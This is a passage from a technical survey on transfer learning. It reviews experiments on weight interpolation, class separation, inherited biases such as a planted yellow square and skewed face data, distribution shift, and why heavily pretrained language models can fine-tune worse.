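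The networks trained from scratch, on about 12,000 target images, took more than twice as many passes as any of the others to reach the same 97% accuracy on the training images, and they were still less accurate on new images. A failure to fit the training data therefore does not explain their lower accuracy, although Hockerts and colleagues stopped every run at 97% and did not test whether longer training would help.

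The training labels came from volunteers, who often disagreed. When Hockerts and colleagues accepted labels with 66% agreement instead of requiring unanimity, the networks became more accurate on difficult images because the training set included more of them. Networks pretrained on ImageNet also improved on easy images. Networks trained from scratch became worse at recognising elephants, but the pretrained ones did not.

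## Experiments on what a fine-tuned model keeps from its proxy

Two networks with the same accuracy can have different weights, rely on different features and fail on different inputs, so final scores leave out much of what pretraining does. Some researchers have therefore compared the weights and features of fine-tuned networks, and others have planted a flaw in the proxy data to see whether its effects survive fine-tuning.

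### The interpolation test

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) asked whether fine-tuned networks end up in the same basin, a region of low loss with no barrier of higher loss within it. They trained ResNet-50 networks on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches, starting some from ImageNet weights and others from random weights.

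The test takes two networks, A and B, trained separately on the same target data, and mixes their weights:

θ_mix = (1 − λ) × θ_A + λ × θ_B

At λ = 0 the mixture is network A, at λ = 1 it is network B, and at λ = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. The experimenters evaluate mixtures along this line without training them further. A and B share a basin if performance stays level along the whole line, and a barrier separates them if it collapses in between. In the earlier example with minima at −1 and 2, the halfway mixture is θ = 0.5, which is on top of the ridge.

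Neyshabur and colleagues found clear barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. They found none between two fine-tuned copies of the ImageNet network, and some of the mixtures were slightly better than either copy. The error rate near each pair of copies fine-tuned on photographs averaged 21.1% and typically varied by less than half a percentage point.

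The fine-tuned copies were also closer together in weight space than two networks trained from scratch. The distance was 193 compared with 815 on photographs, and 200 compared with 255 on X-rays. The X-ray result shows that two networks can have a barrier between them without being much farther apart than the fine-tuned copies.

A barrier can appear merely because two networks learned the same features in a different order, so that averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. One can check for this by comparing their features with a similarity measure that ignores order. On X-rays, one such measure, which runs from 0 to 1, gave 0.82 for an early stage of two fine-tuned copies and 0.01 for the same stage of two networks trained from scratch. In the last stage the figures were 0.16 and 0.04. The networks trained from scratch had learned different features, while the fine-tuned copies had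 kept many in common, mostly in the early layers.

When fine-tuning stays in the pretrained basin, the weights move only a short distance, the result depends less on chance, and developers can average several fine-tuned copies into one network. But if a solution outside the basin is better than any inside it, fine-tuning in small steps won't find it. This could explain why starting from ImageNet weights lowered the AP of Zoph and colleagues' detectors by a point under strong augmentation.

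Fine-tuned copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their answers helps less. In Neyshabur and colleagues' tests, the shared basin was mostly good. The images that only the fine-tuned network got wrong were mostly ambiguous, while the network trained from scratch also got many easy images wrong that the fine-tuned network got right.

The result is less general than it first appeared. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. When the starting weights were random, changing just one of them was enough to produce a barrier between the two trained networks, and reordering the units did not remove it. Pretrained networks tolerated changes orders of magnitude larger. For language models, however, longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable.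 On two of five language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Kwok and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the ordinary randomness of training led fine-tuned language models to different basins.

### Benefits that don't come from recognising shapes

Shared features suggest that pretraining helps because the target task reuses what the network learned about images. To test this, Neyshabur and colleagues cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling smaller blocks destroys more of the shapes but keeps every pixel value.

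On photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the network was reusing its knowledge of shapes. On sketches, which look least like ImageNet photographs, it did not shrink this way. On shuffled images, pretrained networks also kept learning at a fairly steady speed, while networks trained from scratch slowed down drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics, such as the overall distribution of pixel values. The sizes of the pretrained weights may also contribute, as they do in diagonal networks.

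The two benefits also appear at different points in pretraining. When Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned models from successive checkpoints, the gain in training speed had nearly levelled off by the tenth pass through ImageNet, while final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about the sixtieth. ImageNet accuracy jumped at passes 30 and 60, when the learning rate dropped. Checkpoints from just before and just after each jump were about equally good starting points, so a sudden improvement on the proxy does not always help on the target.

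### Class separation

A better proxy score can come with worse features. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses. They then tested every network on eight other image datasets, both by freezing the network and training only a simple classifier on its features (fixed features) and by fine-tuning all the weights.

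They also measured class separation, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average feature distance between two pictures of the same class to the average feature distance between any two pictures. If those averages are 0.2 and 0.8, the separation is 0.75. The table gives six of the nine losses, with accuracy averaged over the eight datasets.

| Pretraining loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Accuracy with fixed features | Accuracy after full fine-tuning |
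|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (the standard loss) | 77.0% | 0.35 | 76.0% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing (discourages full confidence) | 77.6% | 0.42 | 74.3% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy (scores each class separately) | 77.9% | 0.43 | 74.6% | 86.3% |
| Logit penalty (discourages large output scores) | 77.7% | 0.60 | 70.6% | 86.2% |
| Cosine softmax (ignores the length of feature vectors) | 77.9% | 0.64 | 65.8% | 85.1% |
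| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 48.3% | 85.6% |

The standard loss gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best fixed features. Losses that separate the classes more do so by making the network's representations of images in the same class more similar, which removes details that another task may need. A network that only has to recognise a sports car can discard the differences between makes. On a dataset of 196 car models, accuracy with fixed features was 60.3% after pretraining with the standard loss and 36.7% with cosine softmax.

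These losses differ in several ways, so the table alone doesn't establish that separation is the cause. Kornblith and colleagues therefore varied only the temperature of the cosine loss, which controls how sharply the network's scores distinguish between classes. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% and separation from 0.24 to 0.63, while accuracy on the car models fell from 62.9% to 38.6%. Raising it further to 0.08 didn't change accuracy on ImageNet, the proxy, but separation rose to 0.77 and accuracy on the car models fell to 25.7%.

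Separation does help if the target has the same classes as the proxy. On a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes, slightly more separation gave slightly better results. Abnar and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on the final layer's weights improved transfer to some targets, but in Kornblith and colleagues' tests, a similar penalty raised ImageNet accuracy and made the fixed features worse. Kornblith and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped in the other study because its huge proxy dataset shared classes with the targets, though they did not test this.

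After full fine-tuning, the choice of loss usually made little difference. The networks differed mainly in their last third, and fine-tuning changes those layers a lot, usually restoring details that the proxy loss removed. But on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, the fine-tuned network reached 63.4% after the standard loss and only 56.9% after cosine softmax.

### Features that pretraining leaves out

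In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue that supervised pretraining can omit useful features even when the pretraining data include the target task. They attribute this to networks' tendency to keep only as many features as they need to lower the training loss. Once a network has learned one such feature, learning another that carries similar information lowers the loss little further.

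They illustrate this with two possible features, φ₁ and φ₂, and four kinds of input. Inputs with feature values (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the label +, and inputs with (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the label −. No straight line separates the two labels, so a linear classifier does best by misclassifying only the rarest kind of input. If that is (−1, 0), the rule "+ if φ₁ is above ½" classifies all the other inputs correctly. The rule doesn't use φ₂, so a network that keeps only the features it needs won't learn φ₂.

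Suppose the target is one part of this mixture, and half of the target's inputs are (0, 1), a quarter are (1, 0) and a quarter are (−1, 0). A classifier that uses φ₂ can get every case right, but the best linear classifier that uses φ₁ alone gets a quarter of them wrong, however much target data it has.

This example depends on the network being unable to fit all the pretraining data. It also assumes that fine-tuning barely changes the weights and so only recombines existing features. If fine-tuning changed the weights more, the network could learn φ₂ from the target data.

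The experimental evidence comes from earlier work in which Zhang and Bottou trained four ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds and concatenated their features as input to a single linear classifier. On iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of plant and animal species, this reached 46.6% accuracy, compared with 37.9% for one ResNet-50 and 37.3% for one wide network with as many weights as the four together. On ImageNet, the joined networks and the wide one were nearly equal, at 78.2% and 77.6%. The four networks had learned features that were interchangeable for ImageNet but not for iNaturalist.

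Yang and colleagues then held the total amount of pretraining roughly constant:

| Networks joined | Training steps for each | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

Five briefly trained networks together scored 12.5 points higher than one thoroughly trained network on iNaturalist, although they did slightly worse on ImageNet. Part of this gain may come from size, because five networks give the classifier five times as many features to choose from and take about five times as much compute to run. The earlier comparison with a wide network is better evidence that variety matters.

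It is less clear whether more pretraining data would supply the missing features. Yang and colleagues assume unlimited pretraining data, so in their theory more of the same data can't help. Changing the mixture of data might, because the mixture determines which feature the network can do without. The team's experiments varied the number of networks, their width and the length of training, but not the amount of data. They also cite a benchmark of DNA models in which models with more pretraining data did not consistently score higher, but those models also differed in size and design.

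All the joined networks were frozen, and Kornblith and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can nearly eliminate large differences between fixed features. The missing features therefore matter most when developers freeze the network or have too little target data to learn new ones.

### A yellow square on dogs

Pretraining on a proxy can also give a model features that make it worse at the target task. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested this by adding a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, leaving all the labels correct, and training a ResNet-18 on the result. The network learned to associate the square with dogs. They then adapted it to other datasets, none of which contained the square.

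To measure what remained, they took test pictures that the adapted network classified correctly, added the square, and counted how many it then misclassified. A square might cause errors in any network, so they repeated the test on a network pretrained on unaltered ImageNet pictures. The network pretrained with the squares made more of these errors on every target dataset. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Putting the square on more dog pictures made the original network more sensitive to it, but had no clear effect on the adapted one.

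The linear theory predicts this for any feature absent from the target data. Salman and colleagues then added squares to the target pictures at random, so that the square no longer indicated any class. This removed the bias under full fine-tuning but only reduced it when most of the network was frozen. After full fine-tuning, the other network designs they tried were less sensitive than ResNet-18, so the size of the effect in that setting may be specific to ResNet-18.

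Ordinary ImageNet weights carry similar biases. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and networks trained on it respond strongly to the pattern. CIFAR-10 has no such class. Salman and colleagues overlaid the pattern on CIFAR-10 images and found that networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights shifted their predictions heavily towards particular classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not show this shift. Even a target dataset as large as CIFAR-10 may therefore leave a bias in place if it contains no examples to correct it.

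### Correcting an inherited bias

The planted square is an artificial case, and biases involving people are harder to remove. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to tell young faces from old ones. The pretraining data had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. They then adapted the network to a new set with 2,500 faces in each of the four groups. Even after full fine-tuning on this balanced set, the network was more sensitive to gender than one whose pretraining data had also been balanced.

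Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They pretrained one network to recognise gender and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 pictures to detect 11 other attributes, such as earrings. The gender network produced a more biased detector than any of the others for only four of the 11. Extra bias was more likely for attributes that were strongly correlated with gender in the target data or harder to see than gender. It faded with more target data, and was gone at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

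Small changes to the target data reduced the bias further. In one test, a network was fine-tuned on 1,024 pictures in which women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. It wrongly reported eye bags more often for men than for women, by 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share in the training data to 30% cut this gap to 27 points with no loss of performance. Raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points, with a small loss. The test data kept the original 20%, so the training sets that reduced the bias deliberately differed from the data the network would be used on.

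Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between the two studies to Salman and colleagues' use of frozen layers. Frozen layers explain the result with the yellow square, but not the result with young and old faces, where bias remained after full fine-tuning on balanced data. Age may be harder to see than gender, and Wang and Russakovsky found that inherited bias is more likely for attributes that are harder to see.

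They also compared changing the target data with changing the proxy, and found that replacing about 13 fine-tuning pictures helped more than replacing the whole pretraining dataset. The task was to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of pictures from homes around the world, after fine-tuning on 128 pictures. At first, about 13 of these came from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, whose pictures come mostly from richer regions. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy, and one pretrained on a more geographically varied dataset reached 13.1%. Doubling the Dollar Street share to 20% raised the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%.

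### Which distribution shifts pretraining helps with

Bias can also come from the target data, which raises the question of whether pretraining protects against it. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish two ways that the inputs a model receives in use can differ from its fine-tuning data. In an out-of-support shift, some inputs are of a kind absent from the fine-tuning data, such as night-time photographs when the model was trained on daytime ones. In an in-support shift, every input could have occurred in the fine-tuning data, but the proportions change. If 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a model may rely on the setting to tell them apart and fail where most cats are outdoors.

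They hypothesize that pretraining helps only with out-of-support shifts, and they prove this for logistic regression. As in the linear models discussed earlier, the starting weights in logistic regression matter only for inputs that the fine-tuning data don't cover.

Testing this on large networks requires care because pretrained networks are often more accurate on everything. Cohen-Wang and colleagues first plotted accuracy on shifted data against ordinary accuracy for 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, and the points lay close to a line. They then measured how far above that line 55 pretrained networks were, a quantity known as effective robustness. This measure excludes improvements on shifted data that come only from a network being better in general.

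On ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet objects, some pretrained networks were well above the line. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs much like the originals, the best was only 1.8 points above it, even though the largest network had a billion weights and had trained on two billion captioned images.

Sketches and photographs differ in many ways, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also built in-support and out-of-support shifts from the same ImageNet pictures. For the in-support shifts, they either tinted the pictures so that the tint indicated the class during fine-tuning but not in the test, or changed how common each class was. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness to either shift. For the out-of-support shifts, they added tints that were new to the network or turned the test pictures upside down. Pretraining helped substantially with both.

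Natural shifts usually mix pictures that resemble the original data with pictures that don't. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the shifted pictures that looked like ordinary ImageNet ones. On drawings and other artistic renditions, pretraining helped much more with the pictures that looked unlike ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2 it helped little with either group, perhaps because its pictures are harder but not new in kind. On this account, pretraining helps only when the input is unfamiliar, but that unfamiliarity isn't always enough.

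These results narrow the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that pretraining makes networks more robust. Pretraining may help a network cope with unfamiliar inputs, but a larger proxy dataset won't stop the network from learning a misleading shortcut that works on the fine-tuning data.

### A small de-biased fine-tuning set

If pretraining lets a model handle unfamiliar inputs, the fine-tuning dataset doesn't have to cover every kind of input and can be small enough for someone to remove its biases by hand. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits, by training networks to tell blond hair from other colours. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut and misclassify blond men. They judged each network by its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of gender and hair colour.

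The researchers took a few portraits of women and edited a copy of each to have the opposite hair colour. Nothing else changed, so age, hairstyle and background gave no clue to hair colour. A pretrained network fine-tuned on just 64 of these pictures had high overall accuracy and effective robustness. The same network fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. Training from scratch on edited pictures also avoided the shortcut, but accuracy was much lower, even with many more pictures. Balancing the four groups without editing worked less well.

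The edited set contained no men, so the network's ability to judge men's hair had to come partly from pretraining. Relying on pretraining in this way is safe only if the proxy is free of the same bias. In another test, Salman and colleagues took a network pretrained on the biased faces and fine-tuned it on 10,000 women, half young and half old. It still tended to classify men as old. A developer who uses a small de-biased set therefore needs to test the model separately on the groups the set leaves out.

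## Experiments on language models that fine-tune worse after more pretraining

Developers usually choose between pretrained language models by their pretraining loss, which almost always falls with training on more text. Choosing this way works only if the model with the lower loss is also better after fine-tuning. The work on Nexus and the coverage principle showed that models with equal pretraining losses can perform differently later. In other experiments, the model with the lower pretraining loss did worse after fine-tuning.

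### Ossification in small models

An early warning came from Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained Transformers of many sizes on Python code, starting some from random weights and others from pretraining on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. They measured the benefit of pretraining in units of data, as the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

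extra data = 19,000 × D^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining helped as much as adding about 1,000 times that amount of Python. But with 100 times as much Python for fine-tuning, the added amount that pretraining is equivalent to grows by a factor of only 2.3, so the benefit relative to the fine-tuning data shrinks quickly.

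Pretraining hurt the smallest models when there was enough fine-tuning data. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that would have brought a model of their size close to its best possible loss. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because pretraining seemed to have made the weights less adaptable. They trained every model until it stopped improving, so the pretrained weights apparently led to a worse minimum rather than just needing longer fine-tuning.

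The comparison favored training from scratch, however. The training settings came from earlier work on that method, and the team tried only a few other learning rates for fine-tuning. They say better tuning might have let the pretrained models recover and that large models might behave differently, but they tested neither possibility.

### OLMo-1B at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared shorter and longer pretraining using OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter model whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining on about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They fine-tuned each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions and responses, and repeated each run three times. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best score on AlpacaEval,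 which tests how well a model follows instructions by having another language model compare its answers with those of a reference model.

Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily on every benchmark as they were trained on more text. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token model did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token model, scoring up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It also did worse on other tests of reasoning and common sense. Overall, it performed about as well as a fine-tuned model with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the losses here are only a few per cent. They didn't compare these models with one trained from scratch, so the results don't show negative transfer in the usual sense.

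Whether more pretraining hurt depended on the target task. When the same checkpoints were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, their scores on that task kept rising with more pretraining. But the checkpoints with more pretraining also lost more of their general abilities during fine-tuning, and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, this loss outweighed the gain from the extra pretraining.

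The checkpoints all came from one pretraining run whose learning rate fell as training went on, so the later ones had been trained on more text and had also reached lower learning rates. In the same tests, OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no catastrophic overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens.

### Progressive sensitivity

To separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters. Each run used between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text and ended with a learning rate of zero.

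Springer and colleagues first added random noise to the pretrained weights, without any fine-tuning. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, on web text held out from pretraining. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more text, an effect they call progressive sensitivity.

Longer pretraining therefore lowers the starting loss but makes a change to the weights increase the loss by more. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It uses the earlier formula for the increase in loss when the weights move away from a minimum, ½ × distance² × sharpness, but applies it to the pretraining loss.

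| Pretraining tokens | Loss before any change | Sharpness | Loss after moving 0.1 | Loss after moving 0.2 | Loss after moving 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3.50 | 2 | 3.51 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| 20 billion | 3.30 | 4 | 3.32 | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| 40 billion | 3.18 | 6 | 3.21 | 3.30 | 3.66 |
| 80 billion | 3.11 | 10 | 3.16 | 3.31 | 3.91 |
| 160 billion | 3.07 | 16 | 3.15 | 3.39 | 4.35 |

With a move of 0.1, more pretraining lowers the loss at every step in the table. With a move of 0.2, the loss falls until 40 billion tokens and then rises, and with a move of 0.4 it is lowest at 20 billion. In the real models, more noise also made the loss start rising after less pretraining.

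Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. At a given learning rate, the weights moved about the same distance however long pretraining had lasted, so larger weight changes don't explain why the longer-trained models degraded more. Higher learning rates moved the weights farther and made the turning point come earlier in pretraining.

A lower learning rate in fine-tuning can reduce the damage, but the model may then learn less of the target task. Springer and colleagues tested this trade-off by choosing the best learning rate for each target task and checkpoint. With long enough pretraining, the 30-million-parameter models still got worse perplexity on web text for four of the six datasets reported. Perplexity on the target task itself got worse for only two, RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and TREC (sorting questions by type).

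### The linear theory

Springer and colleagues also analysed a network with two linear layers. It learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, largest first, so it learns more of the small features when pretraining is longer.

Suppose a feature has size σ in the pretraining task. Learning it lowers the pretraining loss by σ². Adding noise to both layers afterwards raises the loss by 2dγ²σ because of that feature, where d is the number of dimensions and γ is the strength of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.2, learning a feature of size 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25, and the noise then raises it by 0.10. Learning a feature of size 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.01, and the noise then raises it by 0.02, so the noisy network would have done better without that feature.

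In the version with fine-tuning, the target task has the same features in different sizes. Fine-tuning leaves the features that the network has not learned at zero and moves the learned ones to their target sizes. For example, a feature might have size 1 in pretraining and 3 in the target. If the network never learned this feature, the feature adds 1 to the pretraining loss. If the network learned it and fine-tuning then moved it to 3, it adds (3 − 1)² = 4. Longer pretraining therefore always raises the pretraining loss after fine-tuning if the features learned later are much larger in the target than in pretraining. The formal theorem requires them to be more than four times as large.

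Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights reduces the damage. With λ = 1, the feature in the example stops at 2, halfway between the two sizes. It then adds only 1 to the pretraining loss, but also adds 1 to the target loss, which would otherwise be zero.

The theory explains forgetting, but not why a model would get worse at the target task. In this network, an unlearned feature adds its full squared size to the target loss (9 in the example), and a learned one adds nothing, so more pretraining always helps on the target when there is no penalty. The theory can account for the declines on general benchmarks, but the lower AlpacaEval scores need further explanation. For example, good responses may depend on general abilities that the model has lost.

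### Learning-rate decay

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the growing sensitivity more to the falling learning rate in pretraining than to the amount of text. Their argument starts from a limit on how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. For a loss of ½sθ², where s is the sharpness, each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. If s exceeds 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can therefore settle only where the sharpness is below 20, while a rate of 0.01 allows up to 200. In many networks, sharpness rises during training until it nears this limit, so lowering the learning rate lets it rise further. Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has proved that language models follow the same rule.

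Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on published checkpoints. Some developers keep the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lower it only near the end, so the effect of more text can be separated from the effect of a lower learning rate. In two such models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, sharpness held steady while the learning rate was constant, despite the growing amount of text, and rose steeply once the rate fell. When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints, forgetting also rose sharply at that point in pretraining, and the features inside the fine-tuned model began to differ more from those of the pretrained model.

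The timing is striking, but the evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. Developers often change the training data near the end of pretraining too. Rofin and colleagues measured sharpness by how much the model's predictions changed when noise was added to its weights, which is close to what Springer and colleagues had measured as sensitivity. The result is therefore better evidence of when the fragility appears than of what it consists of.

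This explanation also has to fit the controlled runs, in which every model ended at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more text were still more sensitive. The two may be compatible because a longer run with the same shape of schedule spends more steps at low learning rates. If so, the amount of text matters partly because it lengthens the decay.

The learning rate in fine-tuning has the opposite effect. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each at a range of learning rates. Among models with the same fine-tuning loss, those trained at lower rates had kept more of their general abilities. They recommend the lowest rate that doesn't reduce performance on the target task. Their experiments can't determine that rate, because they measured loss on the fine-tuning data and not performance on new examples of the task.

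### Pretraining without decay

If learning rate decay makes models fragile, pretraining without it should help them fine-tune better. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under several schedules. One held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, and the others lowered it to a tenth of its maximum or to zero. The team then fine-tuned every model on instructions, trying a wide range of learning rates for each. Some models also went through mid-training, an extra phase on selected data before fine-tuning.

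The table gives the results for the constant learning rate, relative to the best result of any schedule with decay. For loss, a positive number is worse. Accuracy and scores are in percentage points.

| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
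| 1B with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six settings, the constant rate gave a worse model before fine-tuning and a better one after it. The gains are small. In the first row, the 0.3-point lead is less than the 0.9-point spread among the schedules with decay. The consistency across settings is stronger evidence than any single row.

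The 1B models trained with decay were also two to three times as sharp. Across seven schedules, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71). Seven models are too few for a reliable estimate, and the schedules differed in other ways that might affect fine-tuning.

Yano and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules at fixed amounts of text. They found that learning-rate decay can make a model a worse starting point for fine-tuning, but their results don't show whether longer pretraining without decay would eventually make a model harder to fine-tune.

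### Sharpness-aware pretraining

A more direct test is to reduce sharpness deliberately. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with an existing method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance uphill, toward higher loss, computes the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. In a narrow valley, the loss rises steeply over that short distance, so training favours broader valleys. Each step takes about twice the usual computation.

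The experiments used models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, pretrained on up to 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code, mathematics, instructions and text about music. Models were compared at the same fine-tuning loss. For the 60-million-parameter models with the most pretraining, learning to write code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining, but by only 0.1 after pretraining with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). The advantage of SAM grew with the amount of pretraining text.

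SAM might have helped only by slowing pretraining, which would have had the same effect as stopping early. To test this, Watts and colleagues also compared models with equal pretraining losses, and the SAM models still forgot less.

Changing the learning rate had similar effects. A higher maximum rate reduced forgetting, even when it was too high for the best pretraining loss. A shorter decay also reduced forgetting. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period tested, led to the least forgetting. All these runs used the same amount of text, so the results give experimental support to part of Rofin and colleagues' explanation.

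To test a larger model, Watts and colleagues continued training OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, for another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard method. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model had a slightly lower average benchmark score, 42.9 against 43.2. After fine-tuning, it had lost 31% less than the standard model on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on an instruction dataset. The paper counts the music dataset among the successes in one place but reports no improvement on it in another. SAM also reduced by 40% the damage from quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory.

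Sharpness at the pretrained weights doesn't fully predict the damage. Springer and colleagues found that when the weights moved far, the loss rose well above what this sharpness implied. Watts and colleagues found that estimating the loss from sharpness usually gave too high a value. The two teams used different models and fine-tuning data, which may explain the disagreement. In both studies, the estimates worked well only for small changes.

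### Weight decay

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied weight decay, the penalty on large weights, which usually has a strength of 0.1. They pretrained models with a range of strengths, fine-tuned them and measured their performance on the fine-tuning task itself. The table shows which of the strengths they tried gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets.

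| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the best fine-tuned model came from stronger weight decay than the setting with the lowest pretraining loss. For the OLMo model with 140 tokens per parameter, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but clearly improved performance after fine-tuning. Even a weight decay of 1.0, with a pretraining loss of 2.706, gave a better fine-tuned model than the default. Higher weight decay still helped when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate in pretraining and the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning.

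This is better evidence of harm to the target than most of the work on forgetting, which measures what the model loses elsewhere. The mechanism may also be different. Han and colleagues found that with stronger weight decay, a simple classifier could predict a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from the model's internal features. The gap between the model's loss on training text and its loss on new text also shrank. They suggest that both changes make a model easier to adapt, but they didn't isolate the effect of either one.

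### Switching gradually to the target

The damage also depends on how fine-tuning begins. In ordinary fine-tuning, the pretraining loss disappears from the objective at the first step. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, replace it gradually by minimising

(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

where α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps. After that, training continues on the fine-tuning loss alone. Like the choice of starting point, a gradual switch can have a lasting effect if several solutions fit the fine-tuning data.

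Patil and colleagues repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with this method and found that it made the heavily pretrained checkpoints less brittle. The pretrained weights alone therefore don't determine how much a model loses during fine-tuning. The method requires pretraining data or a good substitute, which people who download a model often don't have.

### Distant minima or fragile solutions

These results have two possible explanations. The pretraining loss and the target loss may have minima at different weights, so that more pretraining moves the model farther from a minimum of the target loss. Or the pretrained model may become fragile, so that any change to its weights damages it.

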